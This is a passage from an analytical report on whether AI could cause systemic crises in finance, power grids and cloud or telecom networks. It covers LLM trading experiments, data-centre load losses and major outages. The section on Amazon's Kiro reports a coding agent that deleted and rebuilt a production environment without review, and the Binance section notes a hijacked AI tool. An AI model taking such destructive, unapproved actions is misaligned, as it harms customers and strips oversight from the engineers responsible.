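The result therefore depends on a learning method that gives recent payoffs heavy weight and experiments less over time. Anand and colleagues accept that constant experimentation would bring the scores closer to the true averages, but consider it unrealistic because training costs money. A firm that estimated average returns from a long record should also avoid the mistake. Regulators lack systematic data on the kinds of AI that investors use, and the paper recommends that they collect it.

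The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, treats disagreement among the language models as a risk because it makes withdrawals hard to predict. But disagreement can also limit a run. At θ = 0.6, investors who stay receive 1.07 if 15 redeem, but only 0.79 if 29 do.

The disagreement was also easy to change. When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, their reasoning all predicted that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and their decisions closely matched the theory. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from the instructions, fewer models chose the action equivalent to redeeming, although the payoffs were the same. A bank that tests a model with one set of instructions therefore cannot be sure how it will behave with another.

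### Do language models follow the crowd?

Investors can also destabilise a market by copying one another's trades. Hansen and Lee looked for this herding in language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve working paper. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

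The traders buy and sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the asset's value that is right 70 per cent of the time. Before seeing the hint, traders state what they would do if it indicated 100 and what they would do if it indicated 0. A trader who would buy in both cases, after others have mostly bought, is herding.

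In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own hint. In the other, the dealer who sets the price does not know whether there has been any news, so the price adjusts too slowly. Earlier trades then contain information the price does not yet reflect, and following the crowd can be the most profitable choice.

| Share of decisions | People | Language models |
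|---|---|---|
| **Price fully reflects earlier trades** | | |
| Follow the hint, good or bad | 46% | 61% |
| Herd | about 5% | 0% |
| **Price adjusts too slowly** | | |
| Follow the hint, good or bad | 51% | 97% |
| Herd | about 6% | 0% |

The remaining decisions include trading against the crowd and not trading at all. The human herding figures are estimates that Hansen and Lee simulated from the original results.

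The models avoided herding partly by overlooking evidence. In one round of the second version, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. An agent running on Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one, so it decided to buy in the first case and sell in the second. Those values didn't account for the earlier trades. The correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so the agent should have bought either way. Herding was the best choice in 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but they never chose it.

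A model that fails to herd when herding is optimal loses money, so a trading firm has a reason to correct it. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The models needed detailed guidance that would be hard to provide in a real market, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Still, a default model's reluctance to herd is weak evidence of how a model tuned for profit would behave.

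In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) used these patterns of behaviour to simulate longer periods of trading. Prices approached the true value faster with the ordinary models than with people. The typical market did even better with the corrected models, but a few markets followed a wrong hint and never recovered. After 100 rounds, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the markets, but in the worst one it was off by 99.99, almost the largest error possible.

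The colours of the hints mattered too. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad, and switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the hint fell from 99 to 51 per cent. In a quarter of decisions, the models would have sold on good news and bought on bad. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. In a monoculture of Claude 3.5, every trader would have been wrong at once, which the average over four models does not show.

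### From simulated traders to real markets

Other experiments with language models as traders have given conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices mostly stayed close to the asset's underlying value in a type of market where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tested fourteen advanced models and found human habits, such as selling assets that have gained value while keeping those that have lost it, and expecting recent price movements to continue. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with such traders can behave in many ways and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. The choice of models and the rules of the market evidently affect the result, so no single experiment can show how AI traders behave in general.

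The private hints are the least realistic part of the herding experiment. Liu, in a conference discussion also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asks what would count as private information for an AI, since almost everything available to it is public. Suppose 101 traders receive independent hints that are each right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of the traders will be misled at once less than once in 10,000 times. If all 101 instead rely on one model's reading of the news, also right 70 per cent of the time, they will all be misled 30 per cent of the time.

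The bond funds would not be herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, because none of them would be copying another. Their fire sale could therefore happen even if the herding rate were zero. Hansen and Lee recognise this problem and say that AI could make markets move together more if traders use it to interpret information.

Liu also suggests a simpler explanation for the low herding rate. Finance professionals help produce the models' training data and may have taught them not to herd. If so, different training could change the behaviour. The human results are from 2009 and may be out of date, and the language models in both central-bank studies are far behind those of late 2026. Neither experiment includes lenders, other markets or a central bank that can intervene, and Hansen and Lee say they did not try to model a realistic market.

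Both experiments still provide evidence against sweeping claims. Anand and colleagues show that algorithms can start a run that leaves all of them worse off, even though each pursues its own profit, so automated investors are not necessarily less prone to runs than people. Hansen and Lee show that language models do not automatically copy others. Neither result provides a probability that real markets will become more or less stable.

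### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated trading has already played a part in sudden crashes in real markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level. More than half of that fall happened in around five minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

The cause is still disputed. Later that year, US regulators pointed to one fund company, which had used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion in an already volatile market. The exchange where the contracts traded denied that this sale caused the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash.

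Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could bring the same speed to other parts of finance. A recovery half an hour later does little for a fund that had to sell at the bottom, or a bank that lost its deposits in the meantime.

Investigators disagreed about the cause of the 2010 flash crash, even though they had detailed records of the trades and the programs involved were much simpler than today's AI. After a crash involving language models, they would also have to work out why thousands of agents had assessed the same news in the same way.

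### Three different channels

Officials discuss at least three dangers involving AI and finance: financial firms' use of AI, attacks by people who use AI, and a fall in the value of AI companies. Each can occur without the other two.

In April 2026, the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the UK financial system, the Financial Policy Committee, said the evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, in a way that would pose a systemic risk. But it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more AI, and it asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the bank's deputy governor to a committee of Parliament, reports the assessment.

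The finding of low risk applies only while firms' use of AI remains limited, and firms can change how they use AI much faster than regulators can run a survey. Cecchetti and colleagues, writing in late 2025, had to rely on a survey of 85 EU banks from spring 2023, and they warned that it was unlikely to reflect current practice. An assessor who cites the April finding in December should check what firms have adopted since.

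In August 2026, the chair of the Financial Stability Board named cyber risk as the most immediate concern. This is compatible with the Bank of England's finding, because criminals can use AI to attack a bank even if the bank itself uses AI cautiously or not at all. Most cyberattacks harm one firm and its customers. To become systemic, an attack would have to stop a service with few substitutes, such as a major payment system, or frighten people into withdrawing money from many institutions.

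The third channel is a sharp fall in the prices of AI companies and data centres, in which investors have put large sums. This could happen even if no AI system failed and nobody misused one. Large technology companies have paid for most of the construction out of their own earnings, but Breeden reports that borrowing is increasing quickly. The more this investment relies on debt, the more a fall in prices would hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

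AI could cause financial losses by succeeding as well as by disappointing investors. Breeden describes how worries that AI would disrupt software companies contributed to a fall in their share prices in early 2026. The same worries raised doubts about loans to such companies from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. A crisis that began this way would be systemic, but it would not count as a systemic risk from AI if that term covers only risks that arise from the AI systems themselves. A question about how likely AI is to cause a financial crisis could refer to any of the three channels, and each needs its own evidence.

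### What did AI contribute to the Binance theft?

The channels can also overlap in a single event. In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. US authorities blamed North Korean hackers, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

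The AI tool used in this attack belonged to the victim. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Deceiving staff and preparing patiently are old methods. Calling the theft "AI-enabled" would be defensible, since the thieves took over an AI tool, but many readers would think the thieves had used their own AI to break in.

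To judge how much AI contributed to the theft, an investigator would need to know what the thieves could have done without the tool. The theft might have failed if they had no other method, but if they had one, the tool may have saved them some time or made no difference. A list of the steps they took is not enough to judge this, because it leaves out the alternatives. The size of the loss alone also does not make the theft systemic.

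The answer affects what other exchanges should do. To remove a weakness in its own tools, an exchange would have to limit what those tools can access and which actions they can take without a person's approval. Better defences against AI-assisted hackers would not remove that weakness.

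## Could AI cause a large power failure?

AI could contribute to a power failure in two ways. The data centres that run it use a great deal of electricity, and they can disturb a grid by suddenly drawing less. AI software that forecasts demand, advises grid operators or controls equipment could also contribute to a failure. The evidence about data centres is much stronger, because they have already disturbed grids several times, whether or not they were running AI.

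### Why supply and demand must balance from second to second

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators have to produce as much as customers are using at every moment. Most generators are heavy machines that rotate in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If customers suddenly use less electricity, the turbines keep pushing as hard as before, so the machines speed up and the frequency rises. The frequency falls if a power station fails. Equipment disconnects to avoid damage when the frequency moves too far from normal, which can make the imbalance worse.

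Before any controls respond, the frequency changes each second by

f × ΔP / (2E),

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the imbalance in megawatts (MW), and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. The grid that covers most of eastern North America stores something like 1.6 million megawatt-seconds. A sudden loss of 1,500 MW of demand, more than the output of a typical large nuclear reactor, would raise its frequency by about 0.03 Hz per second. On a grid a tenth of the size, the rise would be ten times as fast.

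Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, varies more from place to place. Heavy demand pulls it down, so operators support it with devices such as capacitor banks. If that demand then disappears, the voltage jumps and stays high until an operator or an automatic switch disconnects the capacitors.

### How 1,500 megawatts of demand vanished in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's protection cut it off almost at once, then reconnected it automatically because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, but this one persisted. Repeated attempts to reconnect the line from both ends produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability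 Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. None of the dips lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

The utility's equipment worked correctly, and the data centres disconnected themselves. Their batteries or flywheels take over as soon as the voltage dips. Most battery systems return to the grid once the voltage recovers, but flywheel systems usually start a diesel engine and stay off the grid until staff reconnect them by hand. Some data centres also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move the whole site to backup power until somebody switches it back. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off with it and did not return for hours.

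A data centre can sensibly protect its computers by counting voltage dips. But many neighbouring sites followed similar rules, so one faulty line triggered them all, as in a common-mode failure.

The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage reached 7 per cent above its nominal value, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither rise had endangered the grid, but warned that the risk would increase as the data centres grew. Planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for such a large and sudden drop in demand.

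NERC attributes the whole loss to data centres without saying how much of their work was AI. Gravois (2025), an engineer at the Texas grid operator, describes similar sensitivity to voltage in cryptocurrency mines and traditional data centres, so the cause seems to be the power equipment and its settings. AI matters mainly because it is leading companies to build more and larger data centres. Training AI can also disturb the grid directly, because thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which can make a site's demand swing up and down even when the grid is healthy. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) quotes a NERC warning about large oscillations that develop within seconds and leave little time to respond.

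### A larger repeat in July 2026

Two years later, demand from data centres in the same part of Virginia fell by more than twice as much. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from the utility Dominion and PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | A lightning protection device failed | A wire pulled loose, probably because of badly tightened bolts |
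| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Most of the demand stayed off for hours | Within 30 minutes |

Demand fell in two waves, by 2,970 MW and then by 1,099 MW about a minute later. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes the second wave to the high voltage that followed the first. That would make the event a cascade, with each megawatt lost leading to the loss of another 0.37. However, Dominion's timeline shows the faulty line reconnecting and failing again 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave. If the data centres were responding to the resulting voltage dips, both waves had a common cause. Faster control of high voltage would help against a cascade, while different data centre settings or fewer attempts to reconnect the line would help against repeated dips.

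The frequency stayed well within safe limits. NERC's standards generally forbid generator owners in the eastern grid from setting their units to disconnect for high frequency below 60.5 Hz. If frequency rises in proportion to the demand lost, the grid would have to lose about 20,000 MW at once to reach that level, roughly twice the demand of all the large computing sites that PJM now serves. PJM expects up to 30,000 MW more demand from such sites by 2030, so this margin may shrink. Voltage is harder to extrapolate because it depends on where the loss occurs and what equipment is running nearby. The two main clusters of data centres in northern Virginia have a combined peak of about 6,400 MW, so losing both entirely could remove two-thirds more demand than was lost in July 2026.

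In August, PJM said that the event had no significant effects on the grid's reliability. In November, when it asked federal regulators to approve new rules, it said that such events had posed serious threats to the grid's reliability and safety (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the first describes the outcome and the second what might have happened, but each on its own gives a very different impression of the risk.

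### The alerts and the response

In September 2025, NERC sent the organisations that plan and run the grid a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions and asks for a reply. The replies showed that the operators' models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre demand NERC reviewed (33,282 MW in total) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) notes that many organisations also had no specific procedures for large loads.

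On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asks grid organisations to take seven actions:

1. Collect detailed data on each computing site, including its backup settings, and build models of how it responds.
2. Study how much computing demand the grid can support and how much a plausible fault could remove.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from data storage to AI training.
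4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are running.
5. Fix weaknesses in the network that could cut off computing sites after an ordinary fault, and help their owners to keep them connected.
6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with the sites and give them instructions when the grid is under strain.

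The actions are voluntary, although grid organisations had to answer NERC's questions by 3 August. Most of the questions asked whether an organisation already took each action, when it planned to start and how much work it would take. The replies can therefore show what the organisations intend to do, but not whether a data centre will stay connected during the next fault. The July event is more direct evidence that many would disconnect.

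Since August, the response has moved towards binding rules. On 16 July, six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November. NERC's initial standards will not set the dips that a data centre must withstand, and Wharton expects those requirements in 2027.

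PJM wants to move sooner. It has proposed that from 16 January 2027, new computing sites of 50 MW or more must show that they can stay connected through specified changes in voltage and frequency. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. That seems likely if the sites had followed them, but the rules cannot protect the grid until owners have changed their equipment and someone has tested it. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, wants NERC to take account of the equipment's technical limits and not to single out one industry. Its members face a conflict, because a setting that keeps a site on the grid may expose the site's computers to more disturbances.

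### What AI does in grid control rooms

Grid operators have used machine learning mainly for forecasting. Britain's system operator, for example, uses solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. In 2025, California's operator announced a trial of a generative AI tool that summarises reports about out-of-service equipment for engineers. That same year, PJM began working with Google on tools for processing applications to connect new power stations. None of these tools operates switches on the grid.

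The usual division of work depends on how quickly somebody or something has to act.

| Time available | What acts | Usual role of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a tenth of a second | Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment | None; relays follow fixed settings |
| Seconds | Automatic controls adjust generators | Little; most controls use fixed formulas |
| Minutes to a day ahead | Scheduling software selects power stations, under operators' supervision | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |
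| Minutes to hours | Operators reroute power or order emergency cuts | Summaries, warnings and suggestions |

Companies outside the control room sometimes give software more freedom. Owners of large batteries use automated trading systems that decide when to charge and discharge, partly based on machine-learning forecasts. If many of these systems acted the same way at once, they could disturb the grid, as in the smart-grid scenario by Darius and colleagues. Researchers are also training AI agents to run whole networks. The French operator RTE has organised competitions in which such agents try to keep a simulated grid working, but success in a simulation does not show how an agent would handle a fault that the simulation left out.

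A bad forecast alone is unlikely to black out a well-run grid. In the July 2026 event, PJM had an imbalance of 3.8 per cent of its total demand within about a minute, and the grid recovered in nine minutes. A forecasting error of that size would normally build up more slowly, and operators would see actual demand moving away from the forecast. An unexpected shortage is more dangerous than a surplus, though, because operators can turn power stations down more easily than they can find extra power when every plant is already running. A forecasting model is also most likely to be wrong in weather unlike anything in its training data, which may be when reserves are lowest.

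Software can contribute to a blackout without controlling any equipment. On 14 August 2003, a programming error silenced the alarm system at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that their lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators also blamed overgrown trees and poor monitoring. An AI assistant that left out an important warning could do similar harm, especially if operators had stopped checking the original data.

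No one has publicly traced a major blackout to machine-learning software. This is only moderately reassuring, because operators have so far given such software little authority, and a report on a smaller outage might not mention that a faulty forecast came from machine learning.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which AI did not cause, shows how fast a grid can collapse. According to the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, power stations in southern Spain began disconnecting shortly before 12:33 p.m., and the grid lost about 2,200 MW of generation in some 20 seconds. The voltage rose, which caused more power stations to disconnect, and this raised the voltage further. The lines to France tripped, and the whole mainland grid of both countries was down within half a minute of the first large loss.

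More than 50 million people live in the affected area. Operators restored Portugal's transmission network in about 12 hours and Spain's in just under 16. The event was a national disruption in two countries by area, but its duration was closer to that of a local outage. It was far from a catastrophe in Grey and Segerie's sense, because engineers still had working equipment and could restart the grid with power from France and Morocco.

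The Spanish government's inquiry found that the grid operator had scheduled too few power stations able to control voltage that day. It also found that some of those stations absorbed less of the excess than the rules required, and that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. PJM similarly thinks that Virginia's data centres disconnect too early.

The initial loss of generation in Spain was smaller than the loss of demand in Virginia in July 2026, but only the loss in Spain led to a blackout. The two disturbances were of different kinds, and Virginia belongs to a much larger grid, but the comparison shows that the danger of losing a given number of megawatts depends heavily on the state of the grid at the time. A loss of data-centre demand that operators handle easily on one day could be dangerous on another, when the voltage is already high and few power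 stations can lower it.

AI can also make a blackout's effects worse. When a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. Waymo said that its cars could cross such junctions but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. Relying on remote staff worked for isolated problems but not when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

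### What the evidence supports

A fault on a single line can make data centres stop drawing thousands of megawatts from the grid, and this has happened repeatedly. Such a loss of demand could plausibly start a blackout on a grid with poor voltage control, but none of the events in Virginia did so. Nobody can give a reliable probability of a blackout while grid operators cannot model how most data centres behave.

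For AI that helps run the grid, the evidence supports only the claim that it could contribute to a blackout, mainly by misleading operators or making many devices act together. Experience with forecasting tools provides little information about systems that act without approval, so an operator that gives AI direct control of equipment needs a new assessment.

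## Could AI bring down communications and cloud services?

AI could interrupt these services in two ways. A faulty model, or bad data for a model, could reach a whole network at once, which has already happened on a global scale. An AI agent could also make a harmful change that nobody checked, which reportedly happened in one minor service. Most large outages have had other causes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes that year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

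### How a data file stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. When it fails, visitors see an error page even if the website is working. Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model needs a file that lists the traits of a request it considers, called features. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network because attackers change tactics quickly.

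According to Cloudflare (2025), on 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file so that users could see more tables. The query that builds the file did not specify a database, so it began listing duplicate features. The software reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. The new file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare describes the file as roughly double its normal size, although 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

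| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Visitors start to see errors (the company gives both times) |
| 11:32 | Engineers begin to investigate |
| 13:05 | They move two affected services to older software, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing new files |
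| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Engineers took more than two hours to identify the file as the trigger, then less than an hour to restore most services. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the network sometimes received a good file and sometimes a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. This pattern led the team to suspect a huge attack, as did the coincidental failure of Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment. Meanwhile, most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

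### Was it an AI failure?

The data supply, which is part of a machine-learning system, failed, but the model's predictions did not cause the crash. Any program that handled an oversized file in the same way would have crashed, whether or not the file fed a machine-learning model. However, the model was the reason Cloudflare sent a new file to its whole network every few minutes without testing it on a few machines first.

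Cloudflare first described the trigger as the change in database permissions. *Code Orange* (2026), its account of the repairs, describes the trigger as a failed rollout of the machine-learning classifier. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think the model had misjudged the traffic.

Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which is closer to a model error. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many people as well. This kind of failure can be harder to notice than a crash because the system still produces answers.

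A second outage suggests that how Cloudflare distributed changes mattered more than the bot model. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare rushed out a change to a security tool, and 28 per cent of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. The change did not involve the bot model, but it too reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare now tries most such changes on a small part of the network first and keeps the last working file if it cannot read a new one. In April 2026, more than 200 of its staff practised using emergency routes into the company's systems.

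### What happened with Kiro at Amazon?

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a case in which an AI tool took the damaging action itself. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and its change did not need a second person's approval, as changes normally do. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools.

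Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. The Decoder quotes a narrower statement, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

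The agent's permissions allowed it to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it chose to. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted it, but might have seen that a smaller repair would do. Amazon's reply does not address this. Its main remedy, a mandatory review by a colleague, would help in either case.

An accurate headline would be "AWS cost-tracking tool fails in one region after AI agent deletes its environment, sources say; Amazon blames access settings". "AI takes down AWS" would greatly exaggerate the scale. A much larger AWS failure in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, as Jacobs notes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. "User error interrupts AWS tool" would get the scale right but omit the detail most useful to other companies that use coding agents.

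Such disputes make it hard to count outages that involve AI. After several failures of Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference before staff were due to discuss the document. A researcher who relied on the final version would therefore have counted no outages involving AI. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

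### Monoculture without AI

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows how much damage a shared product can do without any fault in an AI model. The company's security software received regular data files listing signs of attack to look for. One new file made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, so some organisations took days to recover.

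Those computers were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the disruption was severe because many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to the harm it could cause. Spare computers running the same software gave no protection, as the beta-factor model would predict. As at Cloudflare, the program that read the new file could not handle unexpected contents.

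Releasing changes gradually would have limited both failures, but it did not prevent Microsoft's outage of November 2026. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the company's business email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes and users in more than 70 countries had problems. The cause was a defect in an update to the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's services. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft released the update over several weeks from July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Laboratory tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines, on which it was less severe.

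On 12 November, Microsoft's systems moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and chat service, onto these servers while about 14 per cent of their capacity was out of use. The extra load triggered the defect. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others, which failed too. More than 80 per cent of the servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The outage was both a common-mode failure, because the servers shared a defect, and a cascade, because each server that failed added to the load on the rest. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

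JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had technical problems within days of Microsoft's outage, and many people blamed AI. The US Homeland Security Secretary suggested that AI systems able to write code could be contributing. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports no evidence of AI-assisted hacking and little sign of a common cause. Users sent the tracking site Downdetector nearly 6 million US problem reports in seven days, the most in any week for a year, but there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Both can be true because one failure at a company as large as Microsoft can produce a record number of complaints in an otherwise quiet month.

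AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the other failures. AI models can find security holes very quickly, so companies are hurrying to update old software, and hurried updates cause faults. AI also helps engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has traced any of that week's outages to either one.

### How far have telecom operators automated their networks?

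TM Forum, a telecom industry association, grades network autonomy from Level 0, where people do the work, to Level 5, where the network runs itself in all scenarios. At Level 4, it runs itself only in "select scenarios". An operator earns the grade for one defined job rather than its whole network, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026). TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that 20 operators held 53 Level 4 certifications by November 2026, up from 15 at six operators a year earlier. Asia accounted for 87 per cent of the certifications.

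Most networks are less advanced. In an Nvidia survey from late 2025, 88 per cent of organisations placed themselves between Levels 1 and 3, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer service gains*. These self-ratings may be too high. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, said that many large operators are further behind than they claim in public.

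Telecom operators vary widely in how much they let networks run without staff. TelcoTitans describes a Finnish operator that automatically makes software updates and configuration changes after a digital model of the network has predicted their effect on customers. Telenor, a Norwegian group, told the same publication that it was "still in the beginning". Swisscom uses AI agents only "in very restricted cases", according to TahawulTech. Pearce (2026) explains in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that agents more commonly analyse data, find faults and recommend repairs, and that letting them carry out decisions alone is a longer-term aim. People still set the policies, decide what an agent may change and approve the riskier actions.

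These limits protect a network only if operators can tell whether an agent obeys them. TM Forum (2026) surveyed 130 operators and found that 72 per cent considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14 per cent could produce evidence that it was.

In July 2022, a bad configuration change at the Canadian operator Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, many of them for about a day. AI was not involved. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited the routing data reaching the core of the network, and the resulting flood of data overwhelmed the core. Some emergency calls failed, and so did debit card payments across the country. Engineers were slow to find the fault because they relied on the failed network to access the equipment. An AI agent with permission to change routing could make the same mistake. Testing the change on a digital model like the Finnish operator's might reveal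 the problem, provided the model reproduces how the core behaves when overloaded.

### When the manual alternative has gone

*When digital systems fail* (2026) is mainly about losing the ability to work by hand. The joint report by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Paris university Sciences Po argues that many sectors have lost their manual skills and equipment or no longer test them. In one of its scenarios, a solar storm disables power and satellite navigation. Hospital staff who have only used electronic records cannot find patients' information, and bank branches without cash cannot serve customers. In another, a region loses its undersea cables for three weeks and turns to radio and paper, but few people know how to work that way. Aviation is better prepared because pilots can take special training in flying without satellite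 navigation.

The third scenario is a heatwave. All three begin with natural hazards and technical failures rather than AI, and ITU presents them as illustrations, not predictions. The report also cites research in which knock-on effects caused up to 89 per cent of the digital disruptions that followed natural hazards. That figure comes from events such as storms and floods, so it should not appear in an estimate of AI risk. The point about lost skills applies more readily to AI, because a hospital that cannot find its records has the same problem whatever made them unavailable. But the report relies on expert judgement and does not measure how many hospitals or banks could still work by hand.

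The Microsoft outage was a partial test. Some British health staff switched to paper records, but hospitals still cancelled some operations. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* gives more encouraging examples. Residents of Hamilton in New Zealand could pay bills at the council's counter, Brazil's courts suspended their deadlines, and staff at the British health service's supply company could telephone customers. But these alternatives had to last only about a day, and the electricity and telephones were working.

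Hamilton's council kept its online services closed for the weekend while staff checked them, even though Microsoft had begun restoring its own services. AI agents could make this stage of recovery riskier. If a hospital's AI purchasing agent lost its connection halfway through an order, it might send the order again after reconnecting, without checking whether the first one had gone through. Eurasia Review presents this as a hypothetical danger and recommends that a person confirm important transactions before agents resume them.

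### False information in an emergency

A network can also spread harm while working perfectly if people act on false messages. On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 index of US shares dipped by about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes. The local fire department said nothing had happened.

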